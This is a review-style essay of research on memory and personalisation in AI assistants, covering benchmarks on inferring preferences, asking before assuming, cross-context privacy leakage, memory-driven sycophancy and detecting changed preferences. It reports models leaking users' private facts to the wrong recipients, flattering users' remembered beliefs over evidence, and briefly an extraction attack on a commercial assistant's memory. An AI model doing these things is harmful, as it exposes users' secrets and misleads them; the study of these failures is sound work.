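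A cluster of interests does not amount to a social identity. Clustering groups similar things, but the things people do in one role may have little in common. Maya's comedy might involve microphones, late trains and a book about grammar. Her baking would probably form a single cluster, even though she bakes for both her children's birthdays and colleagues' leaving parties. The clusters also don't show how she wants to come across to each group, and an introduction depends mostly on that.

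Recommenders' job is also easier because they can show a few items from every cluster on the same screen. Maya can ignore the items that don't suit her present mood, even if they fill two-thirds of the page. But an introduction she reads aloud has to suit the people in the room all the way through.

### How well do chatbots pick up hints?

A chatbot has to find these differences in ordinary conversation, where people rarely describe themselves. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 invented users who have more than 20,000 preferences between them, most of them hidden in everyday tasks. For example, a user asks for help with an email that happens to show what they like to eat. Some cases are deliberately ambiguous, because the user is trying out a made-up example or has pasted in a message that someone else wrote.

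The simulated user ends a long history with a question that has several reasonable answers, only one of which suits that user. The models either chose from four options or wrote their own answers, which three copies of GPT-5-Chat scored. Leading models were 37–48% accurate according to the paper's abstract, while its results section gives 40–55% for versions of GPT-5. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

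Jiang and colleagues also shortened the histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing material unrelated to the user. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, so the models' main difficulty was probably interpreting the hints, not finding them among irrelevant text.

The models were right more often about preferences that matched stereotypes about people like the user (48.9%) than about neutral preferences (41.6%) or ones that went against the stereotypes (33.0%). They seem to have filled gaps with what is common in the population, which is the problem of Maya's rarest role on a larger scale. They got 42.1% right when the preference was the user's own, but only 17.5% when they had to separate someone else's preference from the user's. The second score varied widely between models, but it is low enough to suggest that the golf example is typical.

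Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the task helped. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that suited the user. Using a running summary of at most 2,048 tokens instead of the full history, it scored 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on the open ones, while GPT-5-Chat scored about 46% on both. However, the same GPT-5 pipeline produced the training and test questions, so Qwen3-4B may have learned partly how GPT-5 writes hints.

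Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how well a model infers a user's preferences. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) note that when a user dislikes something, the three wrong options tend to share it, so a model can pick the odd one out without any information about the user. When they showed models one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores fell closer to chance. Jiang and colleagues filtered out questions that a model could answer without the history, which should reduce this problem. Guo and colleagues also compared four ways of revealing a preference, from stating it outright to letting it emerge through experiences spread over several conversations. Models did worse as the hints became less direct.

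### What if the context is stated?

Some tests make the inference easier by telling the model the context. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants help with a paper. When her collaborator is Dr. Chen, she wants the writing to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed before. When it is Dr. Park, who argued for computational methods, she wants to embrace them. Both cases are work, so an assistant that sorted requests into work, family and comedy would miss the difference. The example is closer to James's idea that we have a social self for each person who carries an image of us.

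Each request in the benchmark names the relevant person, place or thing, and the model has to search eight earlier conversations for the matching preference. None of the ten models scored above 50% on precision (the share of its inferences that were correct) or above 65% on recall (the share of the real preference that it recovered). The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

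*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's preference and the wording of the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. The situations might differ in who is coming along, who the purchase is for or what role the user is in. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. It couldn't distinguish the situations because its input was identical for both, and a search for memories similar to the request has the same limitation.

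When the models chose from four replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, handling both situations correctly in 66.4% of pairs, and most of the others scored 54% to 60%. When they wrote their own answers, no model got both right in more than 18.3% of the pairs scored. In 71% to 92% of pairs, they used the preference both times. This happened even in pairs where the same model had chosen the right replies, so models could often tell the situations apart when they saw the options but didn't act on the difference when writing.

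In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose between replies, it picked the one recommending the urn. When it wrote its own reply, it advised the user to "Skip the urn" and get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, but someone that particular about coffee might prefer to wait. An AI judge scored the written answers, so the exact percentages depend on how it views similar cases, but they are too low for a few debatable cases to explain. A stricter instruction about when to use preferences raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 17.9% to 26.8%, so it still got most pairs wrong.

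The benchmark leaves out answers that cover both possibilities, such as one option if the user is alone and another if they have company. That is reasonable when the situation is clear from the conversation. The situation isn't clear for Maya's introduction, so it would be better to offer two drafts or ask a question.

### Do assistants ask before they assume?

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants recognise when to ask the user for information. It gave seven models control of a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented user, with a history of 3,051 events. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some details. If the user asks for a table at their usual restaurant tomorrow, the model can work out the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask for the time and the number of people because those are specific to this occasion.

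No model asked for more than about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 23% and 40% of the models' requests were unnecessary or repeated. Claude Opus 5 did best, carrying out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a booking, but it got everything right, including the personal details, in only 47.7% of tasks. In some failures, the model didn't treat the missing detail as a choice. Asked to book a round trip but given no dates, for instance, one model left the app's pre-filled dates in place. In others, the model recognised that a detail was missing but guessed it. Qwen3.8-27B often considered in its written reasoning whether to ask, then guessed.

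With more of the user's history, models asked fewer needless questions but didn't get better at identifying what was still missing. Qwen3.8-27B requested 33.6% of the details it needed to ask for when it had no history, but only 21.2% when it had the full history. A long record of past introductions might therefore make Maya's assistant more likely to guess wrong about Thursday.

Ning and colleagues then had two models look for gaps and ask about them before starting each task. For Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the share of necessary details requested from 25.7% to 85.0% and the share of tasks completed correctly from 39.2% to 53.8%. It also raised the number of messages per task from 0.24 to 1.37, and more than half of the model's requests were now unnecessary. If failures and messages are weighted as in Maya's example, asking would prevent about 15 failures per 100 tasks, a benefit of 146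 units, but add 113 messages, a burden of 113 units. The net benefit is small, and a user who minded interruptions a little more would be better off if the model guessed. The gain may also be smaller in everyday use, because the benchmark was designed to use answers that differed from the apps' defaults where possible, so a silent guess usually failed.

How much a question bothers a user depends on the user and the context. Maya might welcome a question on a quiet evening at home and resent it in the middle of a shift. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can learn such differences. They simulated 99 sessions with each of four users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The users had preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as when to act without permission and how to ask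 for missing information. Some of these preferences differed between work and personal life, and the assistant had to learn them from the users' reactions.

Where the preferences differed, assistants with a memory chose correctly in both contexts in only 14–22% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 21.8% for assistants without one. When Li and colleagues supplied the right preference directly, the figure rose to 99.5%, so the models could select the right behaviour but hadn't learned which behaviour went with which context. Television characters are more exaggerated than most people, which should have made the differences easier to learn.

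The memory system that scored lowest here, a text file that the assistant reads in full, had the best overall results for choosing the right behaviour. The file kept users' preferences but tended to lose the context in which they applied. In a personal session, one user asked to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it in a work setting, where the same user wanted the assistant to organise several topics together.

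## How often do assistants bring one part of a person's life into another?

In Li and colleagues' test, assistants carried one user's way of working from personal life into the office, which did little harm. A fact about someone's health or marriage can do much more damage in the wrong setting, even if it is true and the user supplied it. Many researchers explain such cases using contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article. Under this theory, the flow of information should follow the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

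Each flow of information has a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about), a type of information and conditions under which it is shared, such as a promise of confidentiality. A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

Suppose Maya has epilepsy. Her neurologist can tell her family doctor, but would wrong her by telling her manager at the hospital where she works. Only the recipient differs. The sender matters too, so Maya can tell the manager herself, perhaps because a lack of sleep can bring on seizures and she wants fewer night shifts. If the manager promised to use the information only for the rota and then mentioned it in the staff room, he would break the conditions on which she gave it. It also matters whom the information is about. At the end of a shift, Maya may have to tell the next nurse that a patient has epilepsy, but she has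 no such duty to report her own.

So an assistant can't rely on labelling the diagnosis private or public. If the label is "private", the assistant will leave epilepsy out of a message to a new doctor, who needs to know, and if it is "public", the diagnosis may end up in an email to the comedy club. Whether a flow of information is acceptable, $A(s, r, b, t, c)$, depends on its sender, recipient, subject, type and conditions. A fixed label depends only on $t$, so it must be wrong for at least one recipient when the same $t$ is acceptable for one and unacceptable for another.

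People also disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested memory systems that serve several users and based its privacy labels on individual people's survey responses, so the same category of fact could be private for one user and not for another.

### Disclosure and distortion

Misplaced information can do harm through disclosure or distortion. If the assistant mentions Maya's epilepsy to the comedy club, it discloses the fact to someone who shouldn't have it. If she asks for ideas for a new routine and it suggests only calm, restful subjects because it remembers her seizures, she gets a worse answer, even though nobody has learned anything about her. Del Rosario's complaint about his divorce was also about distortion, since only he was reading the replies. Contextual integrity fits disclosure more naturally, because a user who reads about their own divorce already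 knows about it.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a memory affects a text without being mentioned in it. It shows that an adversary can sometimes infer from the text that the model had such a memory. The paper argues that the memory has then already crossed its proper boundary, even if no one can tell what it contains. That seems too strong for an ordinary email. If the comedy club can't tell from Maya's email that she has epilepsy, her secret is safe, though the memory may still have made the email worse.

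### What assistants tell other people

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested what models disclose about people, using ten invented people. Each had about 147 recorded facts, drawn from events such as a divorce or a promotion and covering areas such as health, money, law and relationships. Models wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as asking a loan officer for a loan or describing symptoms to an emergency room, with all of that person's facts in the prompt.

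To decide which facts belonged in which message, the researchers had GPT-5 play three people with different attitudes to privacy: one who guards it closely, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who isn't concerned. They labelled a fact only if all three agreed every time. In the average task, this left about 7 facts the message needed and 84 it should leave out. The remaining 56 or so didn't count either way, so the test covers fairly blatant mistakes.

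Each model wrote five messages per task. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
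| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's 25.1% violation rate means that about 37 of a person's 147 facts leaked at some point in roughly 230 messages, not that a quarter of the messages contained a leak. That is at least 37 leaks, or about one for every six messages, though a few messages could contain many of them. The rate also depends on how much someone uses the assistant. With one message per task, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and repeating every task five times brought it to 25.1%. One discreet email is therefore little evidence that the next will be discreet too.

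The models often chose the right subject but revealed too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14.3% of the financial facts it didn't need. Other leaks were unrelated to the task. A message to emergency room staff mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus, and a message to a bank mentioned the applicant's weight loss.

Telling GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum reduced violations, but it also made the model leave out more of what the recipient needed. Step-by-step reasoning worked better, though Mireshghallah and colleagues compared only one pair of models. The version of Qwen-3 30B that reasoned before answering leaked less than the version that didn't, and its answers were about as complete.

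They suggest that models overshare because developers train them to be helpful, and including everything is an easy way to seem helpful. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Privacy Collapse*. They trained models on harmless office tasks in which the assistant, without asking, used whatever information it could reach, and the models' privacy scores on CIMemories then fell by 15% on average. Training can also reduce oversharing. A method in *It Takes Two* (2026) cut a small Qwen model's violations from about 26% to below 5%.

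The benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was one of the models tested, which may have favoured it. A leak counted only if the message explicitly stated the whole fact, so the test misses hints. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released data has no labels. Some of the missing labels may be for pairs that the researchers deliberately left unlabelled, but the gaps make the results harder to reproduce.

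### Secrets made of harmless facts

CIMemories covers facts that the user has stated in full. An assistant can also reveal something the user never said, by combining facts from different conversations. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a later session lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. None of these facts is sensitive alone, but together they show where and when the user is having counselling. An assistant might then name the clinic in a packing list.

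The researchers built 288 cases like this and tried six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Although they instructed the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need, it stated the whole secret in at least two of three answers in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% of cases when it had the complete conversations. Another reason labels don't work is that the system can't predict, when it stores the booking code, that a later conversation will make the code sensitive.

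Those experiments used research software. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in June and July 2026 by holding conversations as invented users. In a trial with Gemini, 31.9% of the stored information the researchers tested for reached the recipient of an email. However, that trial was a proof of concept for an attack and appears to have used text written to draw the information out, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary emails. More relevant to everyday users, the assistants showed users on average about 20% less than they had stored in memory, so someone who checks the list for misplaced facts may not see all of them.

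### Which inferences do people accept?

CIMemories relied on a model to judge what people want to keep private, whereas Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that used each person's chat history to infer things they hadn't stated. For example, a request for help writing a sick-leave email suggests something about the writer's health, job and relationship with their manager. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half chosen by the participant and half chosen by the tool because they were sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

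People were generally comfortable with the inferences, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average comfort, at 1.74. Those that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, so people were bothered partly because they hadn't expected the system to be able to work such things out.

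Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them weren't worth the system knowing. Twelve people objected to something like the context collapse that Marwick and boyd found on Twitter. One of them said "my primary use is for work" and saw no need for ChatGPT to remember anything about family or emotions. Others objected because the system had mistaken the purpose of a conversation. It inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a business course, and it treated details in a job advertisement as facts about the applicant who had pasted it in.

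The recipient made the largest difference in these ratings. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act for the user. As contextual integrity predicts, the same inference was more acceptable with some recipients than with others. But each question changed the purpose along with the recipient, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The type of information also mattered. With all three recipients, people were less willing to share inferences about relationships than about interests. A label for the type of information could therefore be a reasonable starting point, though it isn't enough to determine whether sharing is acceptable.

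Eighteen people are too few for precise estimates, and the group was young and familiar with AI. People who worry a lot about privacy are probably less likely to upload their chat history for a study, which would make average comfort higher in this group than among users in general.

### Answers that only the user sees

The most direct evidence on distortion comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. *PersistBench* defines cross-domain leakage as the inappropriate influence of information from one part of a user's life on an answer about another. Its benchmark has 500 samples, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories, and human annotators checked all the samples for realism. Of these, 200 test for cross-domain leakage, 200 test whether the model agrees with the user's remembered beliefs, and 100 require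 the memories for a good answer.

In one sample, a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. The memories include a near-drowning years ago and a fear of deep water, and models warned the user about the fear when they should have recommended films. In another, a friend has told the user "I just need some space to figure things out". A former partner had used the same words when ending their relationship, and models treated the friendship as though it were ending too. A third user wants conversation starters for a party and gets advice to talk about Lego and science fiction, although the memories show that classmates bullied them for liking science fiction.

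The researchers tested 18 models. Each model answered every leakage sample three times, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence. A sample counted as a failure if any of the three answers scored 3 or more. The median model failed on 53% of the leakage samples. The table gives results for some of the models, including the best and worst for leakage.

| Model | Leakage, any of three answers | Leakage, one answer | Agreement with remembered beliefs, any of three | Failure to use helpful memories |
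|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 7.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 6.5% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 33.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 55.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

Counting the worst of three answers makes sense if one bad answer does lasting harm. But a user normally sees only one answer, and the median failure rate for one answer is about 28%. The judge was also somewhat stricter than a person who scored 52 of the leakage answers. The judge marked 25 of them as failures, and the person marked 20.

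More importantly, the researchers searched for samples that made models fail, which is a sensible way to build a hard test but means these rates can't show how often a typical user runs into the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidate questions and memories, and three other models answered them. The search then produced variations on the candidates that had caused the clearest failures. The researchers tried the best of these on three more models and kept only those that made these models fail too. Of 875 leakage candidates, 251 remained after this step and the removal of near-duplicates. The final selection alone raised leakage by about 15 percentage points in the five models they checked.

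A control experiment gives a rough idea of how much the selection of memories matters. When the researchers replaced the memories in 50 samples with random ones from other samples, leakage ranged from 2% to 20% across models, compared with 4% to 59.5% for the original pairs. The rate for an ordinary account probably lies between the random and original results. Its memories weren't chosen to cause leakage, but they aren't random either, since people's worries and interests tend to affect several parts of their lives.

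OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since. Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the problem persists. However, their benchmark covers preferences that don't fit the situation, so we can't compare its percentages with those for leakage.

### Agreement with remembered beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Memory can make it worse by giving the model a user's opinions before the user has expressed any in the conversation. Suppose Maya once told her assistant that night shifts do no lasting harm, and months later she asks what research has found about them. She should get the same answer as anyone else. If the assistant plays down the evidence to fit her earlier opinion, she may take its answer as independent support for her own view.

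PersistBench tests for this with questions that have an objective answer and don't invite agreement. The median model failed on 97.8% of the samples, again counting a sample as failed if any of three answers failed. With one answer per sample, the median model failed on about 87% and GPT-5.2, the best model, failed on 36%.

Pulipaka and colleagues say these samples approximate the risk in real use, but that is doubtful because the same kind of search produced them. Memory also doesn't explain all of the failures, since five of the models still failed about 30% of the time on average without any memories. The judge could see the memories even when the model couldn't, so it may have counted some answers as sycophantic when they agreed with the user by coincidence. Still, the gap between 30% and the rates with memory is too large for such errors to explain.

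### What filtering costs

To keep irrelevant memories out of the prompt, the researchers used embedding retrieval to include only memories whose similarity to the question was above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to 0%, and agreement with remembered beliefs from 88% to 14%. But failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so an assistant with no memory would do about as well.

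To see why, let $S_{\text{bad}}$ be the similarity score of a misplaced memory and $S_{\text{good}}$ the score of a helpful one. With a threshold $\tau$, the shares of misplaced memories that get through and of helpful ones that don't are

$$P(S_{\text{bad}} \ge \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad P(S_{\text{good}} < \tau)$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ means fewer misplaced memories are used but more helpful ones are left out. No threshold can keep both errors low, because helpful memories don't reliably score higher than misplaced ones. The former partner's words match the friend's exactly, so that misplaced memory would score high, while the helpful memory of the nut allergy would score low for the birthday cake.

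The 97% failure rate partly reflects strict scoring. Most questions in the helpful set need several memories, and an answer that missed any of them counted as a failure. If a question needs four memories and each independently has a 40% chance of passing the threshold, all four pass less than 3% of the time. So the filter may have let through a fair number of useful memories and still failed nearly every question.

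Using a second language model to choose the memories was less drastic. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failure to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. Agreement with remembered beliefs hardly changed, probably because those memories are relevant. A relevance filter will keep Maya's opinion of night shifts when the question is about night shifts. The mistake is treating her opinion as evidence, and to avoid it, the model must use the memory differently.

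To address this, the researchers tried several instructions with five models. Telling the models to ignore memories by default reduced leakage but also made them less helpful. The best balance came from a prompt that an automated method refined using earlier failures. It told models to separate memories directly relevant to the question from those useful only for tone, and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three models remained highly sycophantic.

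The tradeoff is therefore severe for similarity filters but not inevitable. With every memory in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 missed a helpful one in only 2% of samples and leaked in 18%, far below the median. Keeping separate memories for each part of a person's life might also help, though some questions need facts from more than one part.

A single threshold has a further fault, which is that it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a memory has probability $p$ of being relevant, using it brings a benefit $B$ if it is, and using it does harm $H$ if it isn't. Including it is worthwhile when

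$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

For a nut allergy, $B$ might be 100 and $H$ only 1, so the assistant should consider the allergy even if there is a 1% chance that it matters. For a recent divorce, $B$ might be 2 and $H$ 10, so the assistant should leave it out unless it is at least 83% sure the divorce is relevant. Embedding similarity doesn't measure the benefit or the harm.

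## Can systems tell that a person has changed?

*PACMI* (2026), a paper on managing old memories, notes that a memory can be out of date and still relevant, so filtering memories for relevance won't remove the stale ones. To find out that Maya no longer likes steakhouses, the assistant has to compare what she used to do with what she does now.

A personalised system could average everything in a person's record. It could also use recency weighting, which gives newer evidence more weight, or look for a change point, after which the record follows a different pattern.

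Suppose the record contains 50 restaurants that Maya chose, and only the last five are vegetarian. The average over all 50 is 10% vegetarian. For recency weighting, let $k$ be the number of choices she has made since a given one, and give that choice the weight

$$w_k = 2^{-k/h}$$

Here $h$ is the half-life, the number of further choices after which a choice counts half as much. With a half-life of five, the last five choices have this share of the total weight:

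$$\frac{1-2^{-5/5}}{1-2^{-50/5}} \approx 0.50$$

So the same record makes Maya 10% vegetarian or 50% vegetarian, depending on a setting she has probably never seen.

| Half-life | Vegetarian share after the five meals | Vegetarian meals in a row needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 choices | 82% | 7 |
| 5 choices | 50% | 17 |
| 20 choices | 19% | 61 |
| No decay | 10% | 405 |

If Maya has given up meat, the estimate with the short half-life catches up after seven meals. The plain average needs 405, which would take nearly eight years at one restaurant meal a week. But if those five meals were an exception, the short half-life has already moved the estimate to 82% vegetarian. Discounting old meals quickly makes the estimate overreact to exceptions, while discounting them slowly delays its response to a real change. An intermediate half-life has both problems to a lesser degree.

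Forgetting also discards useful evidence. With a half-life of five choices, Maya's 50 choices give an estimate about as precise as a plain average of 14 choices, so the estimate would fluctuate even if her habits never changed.

Recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots did. In 2009 Yehuda Koren, in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied film ratings from Netflix customers, whose tastes drift over time. *Time effects in recommendations* (2009), a blog post on the paper, quotes his finding that predictions improved as he reduced the discount applied to older ratings. Koren argued that discarding old ratings loses too much information. He instead modelled how customers and films changed over the whole period, which let him separate passing effects from lasting ones and keep what was still useful in the old data.

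A single half-life is also wrong for a memory like Maya's, which mixes different kinds of information. Her taste in restaurants may fade, but a nut allergy doesn't go away just because she hasn't mentioned it for a year.

Change-point detection avoids blending two periods into a figure that describes neither. If Maya's five vegetarian choices had fallen at random among the 50, the chance of all five coming last would be

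$$\frac{1}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{1}{2{,}118{,}760}$$

Something almost certainly changed after the 45th choice. The method can date the change, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change will last.

### A new diet or a vegetarian guest?

Suppose that either Maya has given up meat for good or she has had a vegetarian friend staying for a week. Call the lasting change $C$, the guest $G$ and the five meals $D$. Bayes' rule gives

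$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(G \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid G)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(G)}$$

Both explanations predict five vegetarian meals, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the odds stay the same. If Maya has such a guest about once a year and changes her diet for good about once in five years, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the guest both before and after the meals. A sixth vegetarian meal in the same week wouldn't change them either.

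A meal after the guest has gone home would help show whether Maya has changed. Suppose she would then choose a vegetarian restaurant 95% of the time if she has given up meat and 5% of the time if she hasn't. One such meal multiplies the odds of a lasting change by 19, which raises its probability from 17% to 79%. A second raises it to about 99%. These two meals are stronger evidence than any number of meals during the visit, but a system can use them only if it has kept the dates and knows about the guest. It could also ask Maya whether she has given up meat.

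The assistant doesn't need to know which explanation is right to suggest a restaurant for tonight, because a vegetarian one is the better suggestion under both while the friend is staying. The mistake would be to store "is vegetarian" and use it in March.

The priors matter a great deal, and research on the stability of traits and values is only a rough guide to them because it doesn't track particular choices. Detecting a lasting change also doesn't settle whether the assistant should go along with it.

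### What life events reveal

People often tell an assistant about an event in their lives without saying how it has changed their preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer those changes. It uses generated conversations for 360 invented users, with about 4,300 messages per user over six months. From time to time, a life event changes two to five of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, though some of these show in later conversations.

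One user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and imagery. By the end of November, after a fire at the restaurant and then a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model has to pick one of five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan. Another is an inspiring story, which would have suited her in September, and the rest use other styles, such as quick tips.

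The benchmark has 4,245 questions, and 59% concern a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history. About 9% of candidate questions passed this filter. The filter explains how a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

| Family | Accuracy of each model |
|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.5 52.8%, 3.7 Sonnet 47.8%, Opus 4 45.1%, Sonnet 4.5 34.0%, 3.5 Haiku 32.5%, Sonnet 4 32.2%, 3.5 Sonnet 29.8%, Haiku 4.5 23.0% |
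| Gemini | 3.1 Pro 41.2%, 3 Pro 40.9%, 3 Flash 25.8%, 2.0 Flash 24.7%, 2.5 Pro 22.8%, 2.0 Flash-Lite 20.9%, 2.5 Flash-Lite 19.5%, 2.5 Flash 15.7%, 3.1 Flash-Lite 15.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 24.6%, GPT-4.1 19.5%, o3 16.5%, o1 16.0%, o4-mini 15.3%, o3-mini 14.9%, GPT-5 13.5%, GPT-5 mini 12.5% |

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the difference was small, with averages of 25.1% and 27.9%. Most of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with change, because the models were also bad at working out what these users wanted when their preferences had stayed the same.

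When models answered wrongly and the old preference was among the options, they chose it 29.2% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 31.1% of its errors, and the highest rate for any model was 37.8%. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the rate would be 25%. Every model exceeded that, 23 of them significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to update their picture of the user.

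However, the excess comes almost entirely from the conversations and questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash generated the rest of the benchmark, which includes more than three-quarters of the questions. Their rates were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what evenly spread errors would produce. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences varies less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points depending on which model wrote the questions.

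In some variants of the test, a larger share of errors came from choosing the old preference. With a looser filter, average accuracy was 38.9%, and 54.3% of errors were of this kind. In a version with shorter histories, where the user had last expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the share was 47.7%. So a long gap since the user last mentioned a preference can't fully explain these errors.

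Li and colleagues also gave 200 of the questions to two newer models, and varied what each received.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model had written from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

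Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the evidence wasn't the models' main problem. Adding one sentence from the user did help, which suggests that the models had failed to infer the change from the event, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong. The models did worst when they relied on notes, even though they had instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Products that store summaries may have the same problem.

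Searching the history did not replace inference. On the questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.8% with only the ten most recent messages, an extreme form of fast forgetting. A keyword search did about as badly. It retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% expected from a random draw of the same size, because a message about a fire, for example, shares few words with a question about confidence.

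People can usually infer these changes from the relevant messages. For 60 of the questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference from five options in 86.7% of cases. They had an easier task than the models, because they saw only the relevant messages and knew which preference to think about.

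### How often do events change people?

The benchmark could also reward models for assuming that events change people. Li and colleagues' own data from real people suggest that this assumption is usually wrong. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, each participant described a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. Of the 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% were followed by changes of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings.

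That figure depends heavily on the definition. The share of events is 69.6% if a move of one point counts, and 6.6% if only moves of four points count. The figure also includes ratings that would have moved anyway, since people's answers vary from one fortnight to the next. The participants were mostly under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training. They had planned the experiences, so the study provides little evidence about unplanned events such as a divorce or a diagnosis.

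Still, if the true figure is near 17.5%, an assistant that learns of an event should become less sure of the user's preferences without assuming new ones. Each change in the benchmark has one correct new value, whereas in real life the restaurant owner might have gone on liking stories.

### When is one contradiction enough?

Clicks and views provide far more evidence than conversation, but each one is weak evidence. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 users from more than a million real social media actions, such as likes, comments and skipped posts. The users' 30-day histories average more than 4,000 actions each. GPT-5.5 then inferred preferences from the actions and wrote matching posts, chats and calendar entries.

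Nearly 64% of the actions are skips, and a skip might mean dislike or only that the person was in a hurry. Jiang and colleagues therefore require repeated evidence before inferring a preference. An explicit action, such as a like, adds one point to a possible preference, and an implicit one, such as watching to the end, adds half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needs only 3. They likewise treat isolated contradictions as noise, but accept that a repeated pattern may be a real shift.

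Maya's five vegetarian bookings would score 5 if each counted as explicit. Under this rule, that indicates a short-term interest rather than a lasting preference. This is reasonable after one week, but if she has given up meat, she will need 15 more bookings before her profile shows a lasting preference.

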